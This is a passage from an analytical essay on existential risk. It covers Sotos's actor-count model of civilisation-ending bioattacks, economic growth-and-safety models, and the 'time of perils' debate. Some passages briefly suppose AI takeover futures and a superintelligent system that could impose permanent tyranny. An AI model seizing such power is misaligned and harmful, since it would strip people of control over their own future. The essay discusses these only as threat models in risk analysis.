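Written as a formula, the product looks more precise than it is, because vulnerability has no agreed units and changing one factor can change the others. Liu and colleagues give the example of surveillance with artificial intelligence. It might catch someone preparing a pandemic, but it might also help a dictatorship find its opponents, and it could weaken deterrence by revealing hidden nuclear forces. They also warn that an easy technical fix may give politicians an excuse to ignore the harder problems.

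*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin et al., 2018) sorts dangers by the critical system they threaten, how the harm spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. A pandemic, for example, might threaten human health, spread through air travel, and go unchecked because governments conceal the first cases. Cremer and Kemp go further, concluding from this line of research that it is naive to ask whether a danger such as climate change could kill everyone by itself. They would ask instead how much it adds to the overall chance of extinction. Their question is better for choosing policies, but an explanation of extinction must also include how the harm reaches the last survivors, and a list of interacting stresses does not.

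### Who builds dangerous technology?

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant approach to existential risk "techno-utopian" because it judges catastrophes largely by the loss of a technologically advanced future full of happy beings. They criticise it for leaning towards technological determinism, the belief that technologies will arrive whatever people decide. Their example is Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which ranks artificial intelligence as the largest existential risk of the next century but recommends research to make it safe rather than delaying or stopping it. They also observe that technology billionaires fund much of the research on existential risk, and that the approach suits the interests of elites who help create the danger.

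The history of the atomic bomb supports the view that a theory of technological risk should account for people's choices as well as inventions. Szilard's idea became a weapon only because the American government chose to pay for the Manhattan Project, and many of the scientists who had joined for fear of a German bomb kept working after Germany's defeat. South Africa later chose to dismantle its bombs, and the superpowers scrapped most of theirs.

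Two of Bostrom's four vulnerabilities arise from incentives, and he suggests replacing the single hand drawing inventions from the urn with a crowd of prospectors after "gold and glory, and citations". He also argues that even under determinism people can influence when technologies arrive and in what order. A scientist who says that somebody else would make the discovery anyway forgets that a month's delay may matter. This answers the charge of fatalism well, but Bostrom still says little about which companies, armies or governments want a given technology, and whether anyone could stop them.

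Rivalry is the best argument for his more general approach. An ancient state that refused to adopt cavalry still had to face mounted attackers, and a modern government may expect to face any weapon it gives up. Restraint must also last. If there were a 5% chance each century that someone would break a ban on a fatal technology, the ban would more likely than not fail within 14 centuries. That is far longer than most governments plan for, but very short compared with the age of the galaxy.

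### How each kind of failure would look

If the main danger is that mass destruction becomes easy, the yearly risk of collapse should jump soon after a single discovery, perhaps in a time of peace and prosperity. The attackers would have unrelated motives and live in many countries, and earlier decades would have given no warning. A war that began because each side was afraid of striking second would involve only a few governments and might be over in hours. With harms that build up, such as those from emissions, people would have decades of measurements but fail to agree to act.

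In a fragile world the trigger could be ordinary, such as a drought, a solar storm or a software fault. In the years before a collapse, breakdowns should become larger and take longer to repair, much as recovery slowed among the Pueblo farmers before their crises. The people who depended most on distant suppliers would suffer first, while a farmer who grew her own food with hand tools might hardly notice the loss of satellite navigation. Fragility is therefore more likely to cause collapse than extinction, whereas an engineered disease could reach the farmer too.

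Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will keep happening in complex, tightly coupled systems even when the staff are competent and the safeguards are new. Such accidents would bring down a whole civilisation only if it depended on one such system. If vulnerability matters as much as Liu and colleagues think, the same shock should ruin some societies but not others, depending on their food reserves and how much people trust their governments. If Cremer and Kemp are right, the disaster would probably start with a few powerful organisations that had profited from the risk, and a civilisation able to restrain them could survive and keep most of its technology.

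## How quickly does risk add up as more people gain the power to destroy?

Once mass destruction becomes easy, how long a civilisation survives depends on how many people could cause it and how likely each of them is to do so. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), the mathematician Joshua Cooper argued that any species able to build rockets will soon use its computers to work out its own genetics, and that some individual will then design a germ that kills everyone. In his example, each of 10 billion people has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills half the population, and their civilisation lasts about 8,000 years on average.

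That seems far too long, since 10 billion people with those odds would release about 1,000 agents in the first year. But a figure of this size is possible if the population shrinks with each attack and never recovers, because fewer people means fewer attackers. The first attack would come after about nine hours, on average. Ten attacks in about a year would leave fewer than 10 million people. Once the population was down to 2,400, the next attack would be about 4,000 years away, and the population would reach 1,200 about 8,400 years after the start. On this reading, civilisation would collapse within months, and only a few thousand people would be alive for nearly all of the 8,000 years.

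A single attack of this kind might not cause a collapse. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in a few years, but the kingdoms of England and France survived.

### Sotos's model

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, proposed a simpler model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). It uses E, the number of actors able to end civilisation, and P, the probability that each of them does so in a given year. Sotos defines the end of civilisation in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) as a loss of technology so profound that, for example, people could no longer communicate with other stars, which is a collapse rather than extinction.

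In any year, one actor leaves civilisation standing with probability 1 − P. If the actors are independent of one another, the chance that all E of them do so is (1 − P)^E. The chance of surviving y years is then

S(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey).

The median lifetime is the number of years after which this chance has fallen to one half:

y = ln 0.5 / (E ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.7/(EP).

The mean lifetime is 1/(−E ln(1 − P)). When P is small, −ln(1 − P) is only slightly larger than P, so the approximation 1/(EP) is slightly too high, and the hazard rate is approximately EP.

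Suppose that 10,000 people could end civilisation and that each has a 1 in 10 million chance of doing so in a given year. The hazard rate is then 0.1% a year, and civilisation's median lifetime is about 700 years. The chance that it ends within ten years is about 1%.

Only the product of E and P matters, so 100 people who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance are as dangerous as those 10,000. If the probabilities differ from person to person, one can add them up, as long as none is very large. The total may depend mostly on one person. In an example from Sotos, 2,755 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance give a median lifetime of 251 years. If one of them has a 15% chance instead, the median falls to 4.2 years.

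The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) makes a similar point with a thought experiment. In world A, nearly every citizen has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world. In world B, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. In Sotos's model, if the two populations are the same size, world A is safer as long as its people are less than a quarter as likely as world B's to use the weapons, even though world B looks safer to anyone who considers only the technology.

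For the same reason, a few leaders can pose as great a danger as thousands of people. Sotos puts the number of individuals able to start a global nuclear catastrophe at two. If the hazard rate for nuclear war were 0.6% a year, as in one of the illustrations based on near misses, each of the two would account for 0.3%. Ten thousand biologists would together pose the same risk if each had a 6 in 10 million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from a few actors to many, therefore adds little to the total risk if the new actors are unlikely enough to use it.

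### How many people could do it?

Sotos estimated E for Earth using PubMed, a database of biomedical articles. He counted about 1.56 million authors of articles on genetic techniques, of whom some 180,000 had written five or more between 2008 and 2015. He used authorship as a stand-in for the knowledge needed to create, or at least copy, a germ that could end civilisation.

But authorship is weak evidence that someone could carry out an attack. An article on genetic techniques may be about wheat, inherited heart disease or identifying bodies. Its authors may include a statistician who has never worked in a laboratory and a department head who last did so decades ago. Even a gifted virologist may know little about producing a germ in quantity or spreading it. The count also leaves out capable people who do not publish, such as the staff of secret military laboratories. Even so, 180,000 is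 probably much too high an estimate of how many people could carry out an attack able to end civilisation.

Sotos accepts that knowledge alone may not be enough, so he also counts people who could afford to hire the scientists and buy the equipment. If the cost were $1 billion, 2,755 people and families could have paid it in 2021. At $10 billion the number falls to 228, and at $50 billion to about two dozen. Nobody knows the real cost, and his only support for the $1 billion figure is the opinion of a molecular geneticist he knew. His estimates of E therefore differ by a factor of several thousand, even assuming that such a germ is possible.

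The biologist Kevin Esvelt considers a narrower ability, starting a new pandemic. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) said that as far as anyone knew, no actor had access to a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands were likely to gain access to one in the near future. He reasoned that an attacker needs to know of a virus that would cause a pandemic and to obtain an infectious sample, and that research projects were trying to identify such viruses and publish the results. His later paper, *Delay, Detect, Defend*, estimates that once scientists identify a sequenced virus as capable of causing a pandemic, more than 1,000 people will be able to assemble it. Esvelt expected tens of thousands of skilled people to have access to the necessary information within a decade.

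If Esvelt is right, E can stay at zero for years while biologists publish more papers, then jump past 1,000 because of a single discovery. But his E counts people able to start a pandemic, whereas Sotos's counts people able to end civilisation. A new virus might kill millions of people, as COVID-19 did, without ending civilisation. Esvelt replies that one person with a list of such viruses could start several pandemics at once, but far fewer people may be able to end civilisation that way than to start one pandemic.

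Montague (2023) disputes Sandberg and Nelson's (2020) claim that the spread of biotechnology has multiplied the number of potentially malicious or incompetent actors. He thinks access alone does not create many dangerous actors, because only a constrained kind of research and development effort could create a high-consequence agent, and such an effort would leave a large footprint. If so, E is small, and governments would do better to look for these programmes than to restrict what large numbers of biologists may use.

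Much of the disagreement between Montague and Esvelt is about whether an attacker would have to develop a new agent. That may take a large programme, as Montague argues, but copying an agent whose properties scientists have already published would take much less work. Montague could therefore be right today, but Esvelt could turn out to be right if scientists discover a sufficiently dangerous agent and publish its properties.

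### How likely is each of them to do it?

Nobody has measured P. PubMed gave Sotos data for E, but he had to assume values for P. A one-in-a-million yearly chance sounds tiny, and Sotos thinks it is probably too low even for molecular biologists who know how to collapse civilisation. Yet the median lifetime varies enormously with this guess:

| Yearly probability per actor (P) | E = 1.56 million (all authors) | E = 180,000 (five or more papers) | E = 2,755 (billionaires) |
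|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 5 months | 3.9 years | 250 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 4.4 years | 39 years | 2,500 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 44 years | 390 years | 25,000 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 440 years | 3,900 years | 250,000 years |

Sotos concluded that human civilisation would probably last decades to centuries. The table includes figures in that range, but also some that are much shorter or longer.

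Civilisation's survival since 2015 makes the shortest median survival times unlikely. If all 1.56 million authors had been able to end civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, the chance of surviving the next eleven years would have been about 1 in 30 million. If only 180,000 had been able to, it would have been 14%, which is low but plausible. If each of those 180,000 had instead had a 1 in 10 million chance a year, it would have been 82%, so survival since 2015 is very weak evidence against a median of 39 years.

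Terrorism gives a rough comparison for P. *How big are risks from non-state actors?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a database of attacks from 2010 to 2019 to estimate that there was about one attack a year for every 700,000 people worldwide, and about one for every 3 million in Western countries. So a P of one in a million is about three times the Western rate for attacks of all kinds, most of which kill nobody. Very few terrorists want everyone to die. Groups such as al-Qaeda and the IRA, for example, had political aims that human extinction would have defeated.

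Suppose one Western attack in a thousand would end civilisation if the attackers had the means. P would then be about 1 in 3 billion, and the median lifetime would be over 11,000 years even with 180,000 capable actors. The one in a thousand is as much a guess as Sotos's figures, but the attack rate it multiplies comes from real events.

Biologists might be more or less violent than the average person. Attack rates in the post ranged from about 60 a year per million people who described themselves as Northern Irish nationalists to less than 0.1 per million British and American environmentalists. These figures are rough because the post's estimates of group sizes are often poor. Terrorism statistics also leave out accidents, which Sotos's P should include if a careless researcher could end civilisation just as a malicious one could.

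Uncertainty about P also affects the forecast. An error in P would apply to everyone at once, so the best estimate of next year's risk can be a very poor guide to the next thousand years. Take 10,000 capable actors, and suppose that P is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. The hazard rate is then either 1% a year or 0.001%, with an average of about 0.5%. Putting this average into the formula gives civilisation a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years. But civilisation will almost certainly last that long if the lower value is right, so the real chance is about 50%.

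### Failures and shared motives

Sotos's calculation treats every attempt as a success, unless P already allows for failure. One can include failure by splitting P into a, the chance that a capable person makes an attempt, and s, the share of attempts that succeed, so that P = a × s. If only one attempt in a hundred ends civilisation, the median lifetime is a hundred times longer than if all of them do. The first failed attempt would also warn governments, which might then restrict materials, watch laboratories and stockpile vaccines, lowering both a and s. But a failure could also teach the next attacker what went wrong.

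Independence is a stronger assumption, because some actors, such as members of the same sect, become violent for related reasons. Suppose the actors are perfectly correlated, so in a given year either all of them attack or none does. Each still attacks with probability P, but the chance that at least one attacks is now P rather than about EP. In the example with 10,000 people, the yearly risk falls from 0.1% to 0.00001%, and the median lifetime rises from about 700 years to about 7 million.

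Nobody expects such perfect agreement, but a sect of a hundred people who would only act together counts as one actor, so adding up its members exaggerates the risk. Correlation lowers the total risk here only because P stays fixed. A war or a new ideology could raise P too, by making many people more willing to attack at the same time. Much of a century's risk might then fall within one bad decade, and people could learn little from the quiet years before it about how dangerous it would be.

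### When the number of actors grows

The median of 700 years also assumes that E and P never change. If E grows by 2% a year, the cumulative risk after y years is

EP(e^(0.02y) − 1)/0.02.

Half of all such civilisations have ended when this reaches about 0.7. With the same starting hazard of 0.1% a year, the median lifetime is

ln(1 + 0.02 × 700)/0.02 ≈ 135 years.

The chance of surviving 200 years falls from 82% to about 7%. By then about 550,000 people would be able to end civilisation.

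Growth also makes the starting number much less important. With P at 1 in 10 million, the median lifetimes are roughly:

| Yearly growth in E | Starting from 10,000 actors | Starting from 1,000 actors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 690 years | 6,900 years |
| 1% | 210 years | 430 years |
| 2% | 135 years | 250 years |
| 5% | 70 years | 120 years |

If the number of dangerous people stays constant, a civilisation that starts with a tenth as many lasts ten times as long. If the number grows by 2% a year, starting with a tenth as many adds only about 115 years, because that is how long the number takes to grow tenfold.

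The same arithmetic applies to attempts to restrict access. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and *Delay, Detect, Defend* estimates that secure and universal screening could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. If this reduced E from 10,000 to 100 and kept it there, the median lifetime would rise from about 700 years to about 70,000. If E instead grew by 2% a year after the cut, it would return to 10,000 in about 230 years. Screening would then only delay the danger, but the delay would still be very useful if people spent it building defences.

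The 2% is an illustration, and the hazard need not grow at all. If the hazard again started at 0.1%, but E stayed the same and better defences reduced P by 2% a year, the cumulative risk would never exceed 0.05. Civilisation would have about a 95% chance of surviving this danger for ever.

### Whether defences can keep up

Sotos doubts that defences will improve that fast, because a microbe can spread widely before anyone has developed and distributed a countermeasure. Defenders also need to understand more than attackers, since it is harder to repair a living body than to damage it, and a medicine has to be safe while a weapon does not. An attacker can choose any of many possible weapons, but defenders have to be ready for all of them. Finally, some medical research aims to get past the body's defences, for example to keep a patient's immune system from destroying the viruses that deliver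 gene therapy.

The speed with which scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines does not reassure him, because other germs might be harder to stop. HIV spreads for years before its carriers fall ill, and after four decades there was still no vaccine. He imagines a microbe with this delay, or one that travels through water or on the wind between continents.

Esvelt agrees that viruses can spread faster than vaccines, but he thinks defence is still possible. *Delay, Detect, Defend* proposes slowing the spread of dangerous knowledge with a treaty against testing viruses for their pandemic potential, and requiring those who risk causing a catastrophe to insure against it. It also recommends untargeted sequencing, in which laboratories read all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for known diseases. A sequence that becomes exponentially more common would stand out even if nobody had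 seen it before. In principle, this could reveal a germ with a long silent phase, like the one Sotos fears, while its carriers still felt well.

Some defences also work even when nobody knows which germ to expect. A good respirator filters particles out of the air whatever virus they carry, and people can wear it before a vaccine exists. This weakens Sotos's argument that defenders have to prepare separately for every possible attack. Civilisation can also survive a pandemic that kills a very large number of people if enough power engineers, farmers and nurses stay healthy. To end civilisation, an attacker would have to overcome protective equipment, quarantine and distance in most of the world.

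But these replies describe defences that governments could build, and Sotos's argument about time still applies wherever governments have not built them. If E grows by 2% a year, it doubles about every 35 years, so defences would have to halve P every 35 years to keep the hazard rate constant.

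## Must the risk keep rising as technology advances?

If defences only keep pace with attackers, the hazard rate stays constant, but a civilisation can last for ever only if that rate falls fast enough to keep its cumulative risk finite. Using an economic model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress usually improves the chance of long-term survival, or at least does not reduce it, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

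### Moving faster along the same path

In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, which rises without limit. A level can combine dangerous abilities, such as engineering viruses, with protective ones, such as detecting outbreaks early. If A is the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard rate at that level and v(A) the speed at which technology is then advancing, the cumulative risk is

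X = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA.

The integral adds up the risk over levels of technology instead of over years. The risk at each level is the hazard rate there multiplied by the time spent there, so a civilisation that advances faster runs less risk at each level.

Suppose the hazard rate t years from now is

0.01/(1 + t/100)².

The annual risk starts at 1% and falls to 0.25% after a century. Added up over all time, it comes to 1, which leaves a 37% chance of surviving for ever. A civilisation that went through the same levels of risk twice as fast would have a total of 0.5 and a 61% chance of surviving.

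In this model, a civilisation that stops advancing at a risky level of technology eventually collapses. If the civilisation in the example stopped after a century, its hazard rate would stay at 0.25% a year, and it would more likely than not collapse within another 280 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to the technology of 1924. The hazard rate might then be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

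The speed of technological progress can determine whether a civilisation has any chance of surviving for ever. Suppose the level of technology starts at 1 and the hazard rate is 1% a year divided by that level. If the level rises by 0.02 every year, the hazard rate falls so slowly that the chance of survival approaches zero (it is about 7% after 10,000 years). If the level instead grows by 2% a year, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.5, and the chance of surviving for ever is 61%.

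Faster progress may still look reckless to the people living through it. For example, a civilisation might have to pass through three stages, with hazard rates of 0.2%, 1% and 0.1% a year, before it reaches safety. It would have a 52% chance of getting through if each stage lasted 50 years, and a 72% chance if each lasted 25. But the faster civilisation would reach the dangerous middle stage sooner, so its risk of catastrophe in the first 50 years would be 26%, compared with 10% for the slower one. People who care mainly about their own lifetimes would therefore have a good reason to prefer slower progress.

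None of this shows that the hazard rate will fall. If it never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain whether or not technology speeds up for a while, but speeding up can bring it sooner. If the hazard rate is 0.01% a year at today's level of technology and 1% at every higher level, a civilisation that stops advancing now lasts 10,000 years on average, while one that soon advances further lasts little more than a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten a doomed civilisation's life. They focus on the chance of surviving for ever, but estimating L, the average time for which a civilisation can be detected, also requires knowing how long doomed civilisations last.

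### When danger outruns safety

The result also requires everything that affects the risk to speed up together, including laws, treaties and safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it does not. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, and the safety factor improves on a fixed schedule however fast technology advances:

δ = A × (1 + t)^(−2).

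If t is measured in centuries, the hazard rate starts at 1 per century, or 1% a year. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard rate falls to an eighth of its starting value in three centuries. The cumulative risk approaches 2, which leaves a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the hazard rate still falls, but only by half in three centuries. The cumulative risk grows without limit, and the chance of survival falls towards zero, reaching about 1 in 66 million after 99 centuries.

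People in the second civilisation would correctly see the world becoming safer in every generation, yet their civilisation would be certain to end. A falling hazard rate is therefore weaker evidence of long-term safety than it seems.

The best case for slowing down is that safety may depend on things that take a certain number of years whatever the state of technology, such as negotiating a treaty or training inspectors. Slower progress would give them time to catch up. Whether acceleration helps depends on how much of safety takes a fixed time and how much advances along with technology.

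### Why a richer society might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner next let people respond to the danger. At each moment a planner chooses the share x of potential output to consume and gives up the rest for safety. Giving up output could mean paying for disease monitoring or banning a profitable but dangerous process. Consumption is C = Ax, and the hazard rate is

δ = kA^α x^β,

where k is a constant. With α above zero, better technology always makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. They also assume that β is greater than α, which means that people can reduce the hazard rate without becoming poorer by spending all the gains from new technology on safety. If they could not, the hazard rate would fall only if consumption fell, and surviving for ever would require consumption to fall towards zero.

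The result depends on γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling. People near the ceiling gain little from consuming more but would still lose everything in a catastrophe, so they give up more and more consumption for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises while a society is poor and falls once it is rich. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have claimed to find it in pollution.

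In this model, civilisation has a chance of surviving for ever only if γ is greater than 1. At γ = 1 the hazard rate falls, but too slowly for this, and below 1 it settles at a constant level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with economic research. Their simulation starts in 1949, and they set it up so that today's hazard rate is about 0.1% a year and begins to fall in about 25 years. The chance of surviving for ever from today is then about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. They chose the present hazard rate instead of measuring it, so the 65% is not a forecast.

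The planner in the simulation discounts the future by 2% a year, so its choices require hardly any concern for distant generations. But they eventually require an enormous sacrifice of consumption. In the long run potential output grows by 2% a year and consumption by 0.8%, while the hazard rate falls by 0.4% a year. After three centuries, people would consume about eleven times as much as at first, but less than 3% of what they could produce. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the real sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and measures that people take partly for other reasons. Even so, no government has yet done anything like what the planner does in later years.

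*The AI Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, reaches a more cautious conclusion about AI, and the value of γ is again decisive. In its main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of human extinction, and a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. People keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the expected yearly loss from the risk equals the gain from growth. If γ is 1, they stop after 40 years, 55 times richer, having run a cumulative extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, they stop after four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of about 4%. On these figures, with γ at 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of no more than about one in seven.

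*AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, please!, explains that Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. Someone who cares only about staying alive and has a 1% yearly chance of dying from disease would accept a yearly extinction risk of just under 1% in return for a cure for all diseases. But this calculation leaves out people not yet born.

Jones also assumes that the world is perfectly safe once people stop using AI. In a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to this assumption in earlier models, because stopping does not remove the risk from technologies that already exist. Jones's models still explain how a civilisation might knowingly run a large risk of destroying itself.

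*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares futures in which AI takes over, ranging from an AI that shares human goals and makes everyone rich to failures that end in extinction. In its model, the hazard rate rises with consumption. If nothing offsets that rise and consumption keeps growing, the cumulative risk grows without limit, so greater wealth cannot save the civilisation. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner also consumes more and more, but makes growing sacrifices for safety that more than offset the added danger. The two models therefore differ mainly in whether money can buy enough safety, a question about technology and politics that cannot be settled with either model.

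### When the danger comes from progress itself

The discussion so far has assumed that the danger comes from having a technology. If it comes from developing one instead, moving faster does not reduce the total risk. If ten experiments each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is just under 10%, whether scientists do them in a year or a century.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner include this transition risk by multiplying the hazard rate by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time that the same progress takes. If ζ is 1, it also doubles the yearly risk, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, the yearly risk quadruples and the total doubles, which might happen if nobody had time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. If all the risk is transition risk, stopping progress permanently is the safest choice, the opposite of what the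 first model implies.

Safety policy can reverse the effect of a high ζ, because a planner who sees more danger spends more on reducing it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once a society has begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in their simulation. But the model assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments. This is true of monitoring sewage for new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories are at work, but not of protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that other plausible models would probably give a different answer.

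Their 2025 version combines both kinds of risk. Its abstract concludes that the rate of progress that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". A business blog, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), quotes a passage explaining that this rate can be finite if rapid experimentation is disproportionately dangerous. If progress is already faster than this rate, slowing down reduces the risk, so the blog's claim that slowing down usually makes civilisation less safe does not follow from the passage.

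Suppose that, at today's pace, the state risk on the way to safety adds up to 0.1 and the transition risk to 0.3, with ζ equal to 2. The chance of catastrophe is then 33%. At half the pace, the state risk doubles to 0.2 and the transition risk halves to 0.15, so the chance falls to 30%. At a tenth of the pace, the chance rises to 64% because the state risk has grown tenfold. A moderate slowdown would therefore make this civilisation slightly safer, but almost stopping would make catastrophe nearly twice as likely as it is at today's pace. Nobody knows the real figures for either kind of risk.

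*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to AI by modelling an 18-month period in which the most advanced systems go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. A pause stops the risk of building stronger systems, but the risk from systems already in use continues. A pause is therefore worthwhile only if people use it to make later systems safer.

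In Gan's main plan, learn-then-replay, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path. Computing power quadruples every year in the model, so a company that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety research. If this research is just productive enough for the plan to keep the monthly risk below a set ceiling, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses a similar model, assumes that a year of safety research cuts the hazard from every later system by about 64%. These figures illustrate the argument but are not evidence about AI, because the 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety.

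### Is there a time of perils?

The idea that humanity is in a uniquely dangerous period is older than these models. Carl Sagan guessed in 1963 that a civilisation that survives its first dangerous century is unlikely to destroy itself afterwards. He later called humanity's dangerous period the "time of perils". He thought people had become "powerful without becoming commensurately wise", and that some civilisations learn in time which uses of their knowledge to forbid. Ord agrees, and puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He compares humanity to an adolescent who may still acquire patience, prudence and other virtues.

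The philosopher David Thorstad pointed out how much the value of reducing this century's risk depends on whether the risk later falls. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of lasting two centuries, an 11% chance of lasting ten and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of lasting fifty. If the risk stays at 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only a tenth of a century of human life. If it falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. People who think that the risk is high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important must therefore also think that it will soon fall a very long way.

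Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called the hypothesis "probably false". In the later journal version, *High risk, low reward*, he argues more cautiously that it lacks good support. He points out that people who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and that future technology will be more powerful still. By the same reasoning, we would expect the risk to keep rising.

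Thorstad finds the appeal to wisdom too vague. If humanity became more united, so that each government acted for everyone, the government of a country with 5% of the world's people would act for twenty times as many people as before, and India's or China's for only about six times as many. He thinks even a twentyfold increase is far too little, since risk has to fall by orders of magnitude. He also doubts that voters would keep electing governments much more patient than the voters themselves.

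But a twentyfold increase in how much governments value safety need not mean a twentyfold reduction in risk. If two rivals no longer had reason to fear each other, the risk of war between them might almost disappear, even if neither population became much wiser. Thorstad is right, though, that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why this should happen soon or why it should last.

The economic argument is more detailed, and Thorstad considers it one of the best arguments for the time of perils. He was responding to an earlier version of the model, in which Aschenbrenner treated consumption as the source of risk. Consumption does contribute to climate change, but people who fear engineered diseases or uncontrolled AI worry about what technology makes possible. A society might therefore become more dangerous even if its consumption stopped growing.

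A forum post, *existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, defends the earlier model by arguing that ideas on paper do no direct damage. A civilisation that knows how to build nuclear weapons but never builds any is safe from them. This defence works for technologies that need large factories, but much less well for a published virus sequence, which might give a small team most of what it needs. In the 2024 model, the hazard rate depends on technology itself, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this version withstands Thorstad's criticism.

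It does answer his objection about consumption, but not another, which is that their model assumes people can always buy enough safety by giving up consumption. He gives the example of asteroids. Storing food would help, but full protection would require the ability to deflect a large asteroid, and anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Ord, among others, thinks developing this ability now would be a bad idea. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner himself allowed that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

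The weakest point of the economic argument is its assumption that a single planner sets policy for the whole world. Global safety is a public good, so every country gains by leaving the cost to others, and most of the people who would benefit have not been born. Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, made a related objection to the draft that Aschenbrenner posted online as leopold (2019), *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that treating policy as one choice by the whole world assumes away most of the problem, because a world that made such choices would have no nuclear arsenals. Companies face the same difficulty. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build AI with general human-level abilities. In the model, once the market is large enough, they race even though winning has a negative expected value.

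Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result. They cite work by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley showing that present policy falls far short even by ordinary economic standards. This work also gives some support to the time of perils. If governments have not taken cheap and effective precautions, the hazard rate could fall considerably without new inventions or unusual wisdom, but the work doesn't show that governments will take those precautions.

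Thorstad set aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period. A reply to him, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that creating an AI far more capable than people is a risk humanity runs only once. Either such a system is impossible, or people create it and then either survive or die out. If they survive and the system is benign, it might also remove the other risks, for example by enforcing a ban on biological weapons. This is the most plausible way for risk to fall by several orders of magnitude at once. But a system powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also impose a permanent tyranny, and the argument depends on the system, or its owners, behaving well indefinitely.

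The alternative to a time of perils, that the risk will never fall, is also a strong claim. For the risk to stay at 20% per century for ever, every future generation would have to fail to reduce it, yet governments have already phased out gases that destroy the ozone layer and scrapped most of their nuclear warheads. The evidence does not justify confidence either that the risk will soon become tiny or that it will keep rising.

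### Speeding up the defences

Governments and companies can speed up some technologies while slowing down others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for faster progress, but accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering dangerous diseases may reduce risk more than changing the overall pace. This is the differential development that Bostrom recommends. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, the civilisation whose technology grew as (1 + t)^1.5 was certain to end because its safety factor improved only as (1 + t)^(−2). If better-funded research made the safety factor improve as (1 + t)^(−3), the chance of surviving for ever would rise from zero to 14%, even with technology growing just as fast.

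*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) recommends putting part of the effort to improve science into reducing the risks from new technologies. It compares this with climate policy, where most governments try to keep the economy growing while replacing fossil fuels. It adds that this approach works only if there are separate ways to influence safety and growth. Solar panels can replace a coal plant, but research on how viruses spread may help both people designing vaccines and people designing weapons.

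Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version of this idea "d/acc", for defensive acceleration. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he favours defences that people can use without handing more power to a central authority, such as secure software and cleaner indoor air. This approach avoids the main danger of Bostrom's universal surveillance. But it offers less protection against a weapon that a single person could use to kill almost everyone, since some people would probably not adopt the defences.

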